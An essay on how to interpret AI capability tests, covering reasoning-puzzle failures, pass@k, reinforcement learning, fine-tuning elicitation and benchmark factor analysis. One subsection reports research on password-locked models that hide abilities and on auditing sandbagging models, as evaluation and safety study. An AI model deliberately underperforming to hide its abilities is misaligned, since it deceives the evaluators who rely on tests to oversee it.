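In 2025, researchers disagreed publicly over whether a set of failures came from the models or from the test. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens.

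Two of the puzzles became central to the dispute. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present.

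Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities beyond a certain level of complexity.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the test. It objected partly that writing out every move takes too much text, but by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and argues that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

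*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt continued from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of a single reply can't be the whole explanation. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved back and forth without making progress. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also used the Tower of Hanoi, with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and found that token limits were not the main constraint.

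Lawsen's other objection was correct. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so scores of zero at those sizes are not evidence about the models' abilities. But this doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

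Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their programs were usually correct, although Lawsen acknowledges that there were too few trials for firm conclusions. The program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have remembered it. Either way, they could state a correct method. Shojaee and colleagues had found that supplying the method in the prompt didn't improve results, which suggests that the models' difficulty was in carrying it out.

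A long procedure can fail even if each step is quite reliable. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, would solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks on 73% of attempts, with seven on 28%, with eight on 8%, and with ten almost never. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't help, because one wrong move still makes the attempt fail. But a constant error rate can't be the full explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with ten disks but after fewer than 50 with twelve. If the error rate were constant, the number of disks wouldn't affect how many moves the model typically made before its first mistake.

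The evidence supports only the conclusion that these models could not reliably carry out several hundred moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. It doesn't establish whether they could reason, and neither do Lawsen's programs. Neither side gave the same task to people, many of whom would presumably make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't be used to judge current ones.

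### Human standards and unlimited help

*Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, 2024) describes two mistakes people make when they judge models by human standards. One is to assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, overlooking obstacles such as task demands. The other is to dismiss a model's method because people would do the task differently.

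A critic can make both mistakes with the Tower of Hanoi. They might take a wrong move late in a long list as proof that the model doesn't understand the puzzle, or refuse to count a working program because a person would move the disks by hand. That refusal is fair only if the claim was about carrying out the moves unaided. Rejecting a method because it gives wrong answers is not a bias either. For example, looking only one column ahead for carries fails on some sums, so it is a poor way to add whether a model or a person does it.

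Warnings about unfair obstacles can be taken too far. If testers may always try another prompt, a better scaffold or ten times as many tokens, no failure counts, and nobody can test the claim that a model cannot do something. The help can even do the task for the model, as when the prompt contains the answer.

Testers can limit this problem by deciding in advance which kinds of help don't change the capability being tested. They can also give the same help to a model they have good reason to believe lacks the capability. If that model also succeeds, the help probably explains the success. A summary of earlier work or a larger token budget should pass this check more easily than a list of hints.

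A negative claim can also include a limit, such as "This model cannot do the task with 100 million tokens and these tools." A claim like this is testable and is often enough for a decision. A company that plans to spend a few cents on each customer email doesn't need to know what the model could do for a thousand dollars. A government worried about well-funded attackers does need to know what is possible at that expense, so it should test with much larger budgets and stronger elicitation, including further training.

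### How to report a failure

Readers can judge a reported failure only if they can estimate how likely a capable model was to fail in the same way. Published reports often leave out what they would need. McFadyen and colleagues compiled 61 published descriptions of tests on their five main benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no limit on the number of turns. A useful report of a failure would state:

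- the version of the model, its settings, and its scaffold and tools
- the limits on tokens, time and submissions, and whether the score was still rising when the model reached them
- where the runs failed, and whether the cause was a wrong step, a refusal, the answer format or a limit
- which other conditions the testers tried, and whether the model received any feedback
- how the testers know that the task is solvable and that the model can meet its other demands

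The report's conclusion should then cover only the part of the task that the model attempted. For the first Cooling Tower test, a suitable conclusion would be: "With up to 100 million tokens, the April 2026 checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the IT sections, so the test doesn't show whether it can attack industrial systems. We have not yet tested it on those sections alone." Concluding that "Claude Mythos Preview cannot attack industrial systems" would have been far too broad.

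## Repeated sampling and further training as tests of hidden ability

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the fiftieth attempt, or after training on a few similar problems. Testers use both methods, along with larger token budgets and better scaffolds, to look for abilities that an ordinary test misses. Successes found this way are harder to interpret, because fifty attempts give a model fifty chances to guess, and training can teach it the ability the tester was looking for.

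### At least one success in k attempts

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems they had written by hand. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. They measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems.

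Making exactly *k* attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead made *n* = 200 attempts, counted the *c* successes, and calculated how often a random selection of *k* attempts would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only failures. If a model succeeds in 1 of 10 attempts, 126 of the 252 ways to pick five attempts leave out the success, so pass@5 is 0.5. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler formula, which treats the success rate as exactly 0.1 and gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, is biased. Its estimates are too low on average because chance errors in the estimated success rate don't cancel out once the formula raises the estimated failure rate to a power.

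The best amount of randomness in a model's choice of words also depends on *k*. One of the Codex models did best with little randomness when it had one attempt and with much more when it had 100, since varied attempts are more likely to include a right one. A comparison that uses one setting throughout may therefore favour either small or large values of *k*.

### How guessing inflates the score

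If a model without the ability has probability *g* of guessing correctly on one attempt, its probability of guessing correctly at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *g*)ᵏ. The table shows how quickly this probability grows for a model that picks answers at random.

| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
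| 30 | 3% | 42% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 (0 to 999) | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 63% |

Answers on the AIME mathematics exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 256 attempts at each problem, random guessing would produce the correct answer to about seven of a year's 30 problems, and a model that could rule out some of the numbers would do better.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got a perfect score on a set of probability problems when it had 8,192 attempts at each. The answers to these problems took only 30 different values. The paper proposes counting a problem as solved only if the model gets it right in at least a certain share of attempts. On harder mathematics problems, the same model solved 14.9% when the threshold was 20% of attempts, but only 1.1% when it was 80%.

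Requiring a high success rate can also hide a real ability. A long program that passes every test is good evidence of ability even if the model wrote it only once in 200 attempts, because it is very unlikely to have done so by luck. Testers can allow more attempts when the answer is harder to guess.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Pass@k became central to a dispute over how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each training problem, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves accuracy on mathematics and programming. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they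 could already do.

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after the training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models overtook them as *k* grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell. They concluded that the training had made the models produce existing solutions more often but lose some of the rare ones.

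The researchers had anticipated the objection that the base model might be guessing. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They also read the base model's reasoning on the GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. At least one solution was valid for 24 of 25 such problems, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems. This is convincing evidence that the base model could solve some problems that it nearly always failed, but 31 problems aren't enough to determine how much of a whole pass@k curve comes from guessing. The evidence that the trained model's solutions were already probable for the base model is weaker, because it comes from two problems.

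Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k counts right answers even when the reasoning is wrong. They used a smaller language model to judge the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended.

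The judge could be wrong, so Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, which the base model could solve within a few attempts, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva. The reply weakens the claim that base models always catch up, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds ability in general. We also can't tell from a gap at 1,024 attempts whether the base model would never produce a solution or would produce it once in 10,000 attempts.

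With unlimited attempts, any language model could eventually produce any answer, as Harding and Sharadin's UNIFORM could. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore considers how many problems a model can solve with a large but finite amount of computation. By this standard, an ability can be new even if the base model would eventually have produced the answer by chance.

### Training on problems the base model never solves

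Others replied that the training in these comparisons was too short or used the wrong problems. This training relies on differences between attempts, so it has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that several more elaborate training methods also failed on such a problem, but adding easier examples eventually let the model solve it.

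Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, overcame the same obstacle by giving partial credit. They based their task on a computer game about sorting robots, and invented a programming language for it so that no model could have seen the solutions. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, and it made no progress when training rewarded only complete solutions. The researchers then rewarded programs for each check they passed, before switching back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, then suddenly improved until it could solve all 100.

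This is strong evidence that training can supply an ability. The base model can't have been producing enough complete solutions to learn from, or the first method would have worked. But the result comes from one narrow kind of puzzle, with a reward that increased as the model got closer to a solution.

Both sides could be right about the problems they tested. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on word problems that needed two to ten arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They counted an attempt as correct only if every step was right. Reinforcement learning didn't raise pass@128 on problems of familiar lengths, but it raised it by up to 42 points on longer ones if the training used problems just beyond the familiar range. Yue and colleagues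 had mostly used kinds of mathematics and programming tasks that are common in training data, where one would expect little gain at large *k* given this result.

*AuXSpec* (2026), a more recent paper, is less favourable to the view that base models catch up. It reports on a model trained by reinforcement learning to write formal specifications for programs, which are much harder to guess than a number. Within 256 attempts, the model solved 33 of about 300 problems only after this training, and one only before it. The gap in the share of problems solved was still shrinking, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier model might have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

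Some of the disagreement is over whether combining old skills counts as a new skill. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that it does, and that models learn to combine skills during reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned this only if they had already seen some two-part problems. Reinforcement learning then extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without the two-part examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), which used generated mathematics problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero when a problem needed a new strategy.

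Part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from existing ability. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin every reply with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The word contains no information about the problems, so the base model must already have been able to solve them more often than it did.

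They also used the trained model's choice of the next word or word piece wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Those few choices could contain what the trained model had learned, just as advice on two moves in fifty could decide a chess game. The result therefore doesn't show that the base model had nearly the whole ability, even though it wrote the other 96%.

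### Improvement from a few examples

Testers can also train a model and see how quickly it improves. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls this elicitation if the training only makes behaviour already within the model's reach more reliable, and creation if it extends that reach. A higher score alone doesn't show which has happened, but the amount of training gives a clue.

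One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so if a model fails most programming problems but solves most of them after being given one solution, the example probably showed it what kind of reply to give. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, so twenty answers carry at most 40 bits, about as much as five typed characters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for separating teaching from elicitation in fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task.

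Models can learn some abilities quickly, though, so training, like other kinds of help, should also be tried on a comparison model known to lack the ability. Suppose that twenty examples raise a model's score from 10% to 70%. If the same examples raise the comparison model's score to 65%, they probably taught both models the task. If the comparison model's score stays at 10%, the first model must have had something that the other lacked. The comparison model's score after training plays the same role as the guess rate on an ordinary test.

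Zhang, Neubig and Yue made a comparison of this kind with their small models. In a second experiment, the models had seen word problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-operation problems, or none, in another, such as a school. All of them then received the same reinforcement learning on both settings. Models for which the second setting had made up none or 0.1% of the earlier data couldn't transfer their skill to it, while those with 1% learned to solve even its 20-operation problems. Reinforcement learning therefore couldn't supply the ability without a small amount of earlier experience in the setting, but with that experience it took the models far beyond the two-operation problems they had seen there.

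Without such a comparison, the same improvement can support opposite conclusions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. They then ran three rounds of training that each began with about 20 solutions written by a teacher model, and pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models. They believe the teacher introduced new ways of reasoning. Yue and colleagues had likewise found that training on a stronger model's reasoning improved results at every *k*. But with only about 60 teacher solutions in total, the training may instead have brought out reasoning the models could already do.

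### Models whose hidden abilities are known

To find out how well training reveals abilities, researchers need models that have an ability but don't show it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. They used the password to measure what a model could do, then tried to reach the same score without it.

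A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice exam questions required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because an answer letter contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually recovered hidden performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Demonstrations from a weaker model often left scores far below the true level, however many were used. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers, recovered most of the programming ability but did badly on mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a right answer to reinforce. Training can therefore have a high slip rate. If a model's ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations, its failure to improve after training is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

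Abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained a model to be good at the task and added the password afterwards, so the ability was well practised and the lock was fairly superficial. In a small experiment with a simpler task, models that had the password from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples. Abilities can also stay hidden without any lock, as when Hu and Frank's direct questions failed to reveal what a model could already do early in its training.

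Training on a correct demonstration may improve ordinary models as well as those hiding abilities, which makes it hard to work out why a score was low. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise in which auditors could not reliably tell the two kinds of model apart. Training on one correct demonstration restored the full scores of models that were hiding abilities, but it sometimes raised ordinary models' scores too.

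For some decisions, it doesn't matter whether training revealed an ability or supplied it. A developer who plans to publish a model for anyone to download should consider any ability that training on a few dozen examples can produce, because users can do that training themselves. The distinction does matter for a researcher who claims that the model could already do the task before the training, and supporting that claim requires the comparison model.

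## Statistical studies across many models and tasks

A comparison model helps researchers interpret a single result. In statistical studies, they extend the comparison to dozens or thousands of models and questions, and look for a few abilities that would explain the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Psychologists call these abilities latent because researchers can't observe them directly and have to estimate them from the answers. The estimates depend on the formula researchers choose to relate abilities to answers.

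### From answers to abilities

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, has the simplest formula:

observed score = true score + error

The error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score, so it cancels out over enough questions. Jo and Wilson point out that nearly all AI evaluations rely on this theory without stating it, because they report the share of right answers. This scoring counts every question equally, however hard or confusing it is.

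Item response theory gives each question properties of its own:

probability of success = σ(a·θ − b)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(2) is 0.88. Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of many models. A question has a high a if the models that did well on the rest of the test usually got it right.

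Suppose two models answer four questions of equal difficulty (b = 0). Questions 3 and 4 discriminate poorly between strong and weak models, perhaps because their wording is confusing.

| Question | a | Chance of success if θ = −1 | Chance of success if θ = 1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12% | 88% | right | wrong |
| 2 | 2 | 12% | 88% | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | wrong | right |
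| 4 | 0.5 | 38% | 62% | wrong | right |

Both models score 50%, so classical test theory gives them the same result. Item response theory estimates θ as the value that makes a model's answers most probable, which is 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B. By these estimates, A would get another question like the first one right 85% of the time, and B 15%. With only four questions, though, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.9, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

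If all four questions had the same a, the two models would get the same ability estimate even if A had solved the two hardest and B the two easiest. Difficulty does affect the estimate when the scores come from different tests. In Jo and Wilson's results, a Qwen model was equally accurate on a task about word categories and a task about sarcasm, but got a higher ability estimate on word categories because those questions were harder.

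Skill-mastery models replace the single number with a list of skills that an AI model either has or lacks. The researcher states which skills each question needs and allows for slips and guesses. Some questions need all of their listed skills, as 3 + 4 − 1 needs both addition and subtraction. Others need only one of them, as when an AI model can multiply either by working through the steps or by running code.

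The choice between requiring all of a set of skills and requiring any one of them changes what can be inferred from an answer. If a question needs every skill, a pass counts in favour of the model having all of them, but a failure suggests only that it lacks at least one. If any one skill is enough, a pass suggests only that the model has at least one, while a failure counts against it having any.

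### When rewording changes the score

These formulas treat whatever ability doesn't explain as random noise, although language models' errors are partly systematic. Jo and Wilson therefore add a term for the wording of the question:

observed score = true score + effect of the wording + error

Researchers can recover the true score only if the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways to phrase a question. But benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question, and all the questions come from the same people or the same process. So even a thousand questions that cover a subject well may represent only one style of writing.

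Testers can reduce the problem by giving each question in several wordings. They shouldn't treat ten wordings each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent results, so Jo and Wilson calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their wordings. Testers still have to decide how to produce the new wordings, and nobody knows all the ways people would ask. For a product already in use, a sample of customers' real questions would probably be a better guide than automatic paraphrases.

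Jo and Wilson then applied four theories to the same answers, which came from seven small open models on eight tasks worded in many ways. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. The results differed more when Jo and Wilson estimated separate skills. One analysis assumed that recommending films requires social reasoning, so it could explain poor recommendations only by lowering the models' social reasoning scores. Another analysis included world knowledge as well. It attributed much of the failure to missing knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

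The answers alone don't show which analysis is right. Testers might find out by putting the relevant facts about the films in the prompt and seeing whether the recommendations improve. Jo and Wilson don't say which theory is correct, but they recommend that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and repeat the analysis under other plausible theories. Anyone who concludes that a model lacks social reasoning needs these checks, though an engineer who only wants to know whether a new version outperforms the previous one may not.

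### Rating what each question demands

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from how models perform on it, so the estimate can change when new models are added to the sample. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by rating the questions themselves. Their preprint led to a 2026 article in *Nature*, according to the AlphaGalileo press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

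They wrote 18 rubrics. Each describes levels of demand from 0 to "5 or more" and gives three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long it takes, and a separate score records how hard the answer is to guess. The levels are meant to be comparable across rubrics. As a rule of thumb, one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5.

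GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and plotted each model's success against demand, one scale at a time. To limit interference from other demands, they used only questions on which no other demand was rated higher. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which the fitted curve passes 50% success, so a model with an ability of 4 should fail about half of the questions at level 4.

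For example, Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the selected natural science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If someone repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. This makes ability more stable than accuracy when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. Abilities above 5 are less certain because they lie beyond the levels of the rated questions. To fit the curves, the researchers added an imaginary result of zero success at level 20 and gave it half the total weight.

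The ability profiles suggest that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length helps with logic and mathematics. Such training also seemed to help with understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. According to the ratings, a set of civil service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities.

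Finally, Zhou and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. For each model, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the ratings and compared it with two others. One used numerical summaries of the words in the question (embeddings), and the other was a Llama model fine-tuned on the question text. The table gives the chance that a predictor assigned a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

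| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model at telling successes from failures. They did better on unfamiliar tasks, and their predicted probabilities matched actual success rates more closely. For new benchmarks, the average mismatch was 3.7 percentage points with the ratings and 12.1 with the fine-tuned model. Even so, a figure of 0.747 means the predictor put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop from familiar tasks to new benchmarks was larger for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure fell from 0.853 to 0.710, partly because the collection had few questions hard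 enough to challenge it.

Good predictions show that the ratings contain information about difficulty, but not that a model has 18 separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted success about as well as the full set. Hard questions also tend to be hard in several ways, and the ratings for learning and abstraction had correlations above 0.8 with two others. An apparent limit in one ability may therefore reflect a limit in another ability that the same questions require. Testers could check this by writing pairs of questions that differ in only one demand.

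### People wrote the scales and a language model applied them

The method depends on GPT-4o applying the rubrics as people would. To check this, five people rated 50 questions on each scale, with three raters per question, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect, 0 is what random ratings would give, and 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people before their discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the people's final ratings.

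By the usual formula for the index, 0.86 on a six-level scale still leaves a typical gap of about 0.9 levels between GPT-4o's ratings and the people's. One level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can answer. All five human raters also co-wrote the paper, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

One of the paper's examples casts doubt on the tenfold rule. The paper suggests that a well-known false-belief puzzle about two girls and a marble might be at level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that about one person in a thousand could solve it. Yet most children can solve it by about age five. The ratings may still put questions in a sensible order on each scale, but this example makes it hard to believe that a 4 in social understanding is as demanding as a 4 in chemistry.

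GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. If its ratings partly reflected what was difficult for it in particular, its results should be unusually easy to predict. They were the most predictable on familiar tasks, but by a small margin, at 0.882 compared with 0.870 for Llama 3.1 405B. This suggests that any such bias was small.

The selection of questions is a bigger concern. The team removed 16% of the original questions because GPT-4o judged the official answer wrong or the question subjective or ambiguous. A person who checked 50 of the answers that GPT-4o had called wrong agreed with it on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about the rest. The team may therefore have removed some sound questions that GPT-4o couldn't solve, which would have raised GPT-4o's score.

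*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), by another team, used 16 of the scales to choose small sets of questions that represent a whole benchmark. It predicted models' full scores on a public leaderboard from 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2%, and didn't need the results from hundreds of earlier models that methods based on item response theory usually require. This supports the idea that the ratings describe how questions differ, but the method would work just as well if some of the scales were misnamed.

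### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

Most statistical studies start from benchmark scores rather than the questions. Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus an error specific to that benchmark. The weights, called loadings, show how strongly each score depends on each factor. If mathematics is a distinct ability, scores on two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a history test, as a network of constructs would also predict.

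*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. Models that did better on one task tended to do better on every other, with an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Larger models, which have more parameters (adjustable values), also tended to score higher on this factor, so Kearns suspected that it largely reflected size.

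His alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as separate from the capabilities it influences. Those capabilities, plus error, produce the scores. The relationship follows an S-shaped curve, because a score can't rise above 100% or stay much below what guessing would give. In this model no factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

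Kearns presents this as removing a factor that had stood in for size, but his other results suggest that the curve broke up the dominant factor. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%, and the three factors in the full model still tracked size. Subtracting what size predicts from every score, a more direct check of its influence, lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for part of the agreement between tasks, but not most of it.

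Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict the best models' scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method that doesn't allow for errors particular to one benchmark. The improvement was not statistically significant, and a single task accounted for about 70% of it.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied similar methods to newer models and a more practical question, whether economic benchmarks measure anything that general test-taking doesn't. These benchmarks, which leaderboards now include, imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with tools. The data came from a leaderboard run by the testing company Artificial Analysis in July 2026, and 96 model configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, four of them economic. A configuration is a model at one reasoning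 setting, so some models appeared more than once.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and used two tests. The structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They didn't, because only one factor explained more variation than random data of the same size would. The predictive test checked whether three factors, calculated from the other 11 benchmarks, would predict an economic score better than a simple average of those benchmarks. The factors predicted 81% of the variation and the average predicted 77%, a small difference but unlikely to be due to chance. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

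Zhu describes these results as a disagreement between two tests of validity, but they are easier to reconcile given what each test compares. Three factors also predicted the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, by a slightly larger margin than for the economic ones. The predictive test therefore shows that one number leaves out some differences between models, but not that those differences have anything to do with economic work. Zhu acknowledges this and notes that a sharper test would leave out all four economic benchmarks at once, since in this one the other three could help to predict each.

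Both studies analyse total scores, which can hide differences between questions in the same benchmark. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, which uses a form of item response theory to estimate several abilities for each model and how much each question depends on each ability. Ai2 applied it to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what the benchmarks were for. The analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

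Many benchmarks matched their stated purpose, but some didn't:

- BBQ is a test of social bias, but its scores depended much more on reasoning than on safety. A low score may mean that a model lost track of who was who in the question.
- HarmBench tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Most of its questions depended on safety, but requests for copyrighted song lyrics did so much less.
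- WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge and counts a failure to supply it as the desired result. Models that were better at reasoning therefore scored lower, and a model could do well just by knowing very little.

The two dimensions are less surprising than these details. Ten of the benchmarks came from a safety collection and six measured reasoning, so a split between safety and reasoning was likely. Ai2 found the same two dimensions each time it repeated the analysis, but a different set of benchmarks might well produce different dimensions. Zhu lists earlier studies that found three factors in one set of results and eight in another, partly because they used different rules for how many factors to keep.

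### What a common factor shows

A factor summarises differences between models. If one factor accounts for most of the variation in scores, a model's scores on a few benchmarks predict its other scores fairly well, as long as the model resembles those in the sample. It doesn't follow that a single ability produces all the scores.

Unrelated skills can improve together because they share a cause. Suppose developers keep adding chemistry papers and Portuguese novels to their training data, so newer models are better at both chemistry and Portuguese. If release date accounts for half of the variation in each skill and the skills have nothing else in common, they will still have a correlation of 0.5. Half is a realistic share, since release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor.

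Researchers can adjust for date or size, but the adjustment may remove too much. Children's reading improves with age, so a study that subtracted the effect of age would discard much of the real difference in their reading ability. Similarly, if larger models reason better partly because of their size, adjusting for size would remove real differences in reasoning. Zhu accepts that the part of a score that follows release date includes real progress, but leaderboard data can't separate that progress from other effects of release date. Researchers could learn more by training models of the same size on different data and checking which scores change together.

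The sample of models is also a problem, because developers may publish only the models that do well, and many published models are close relatives. An earlier study of the leaderboard that Kearns used reduced 3,862 models to 591, mainly to remove redundant ones. If hundreds of models descend from the same few originals, their scores may rise and fall together because of one company's decisions about training data.

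A pattern across models also may not hold within a single model. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a given typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, models that are good at mathematics may also be good at following instructions, but extra training in mathematics could make a particular model worse at following them.

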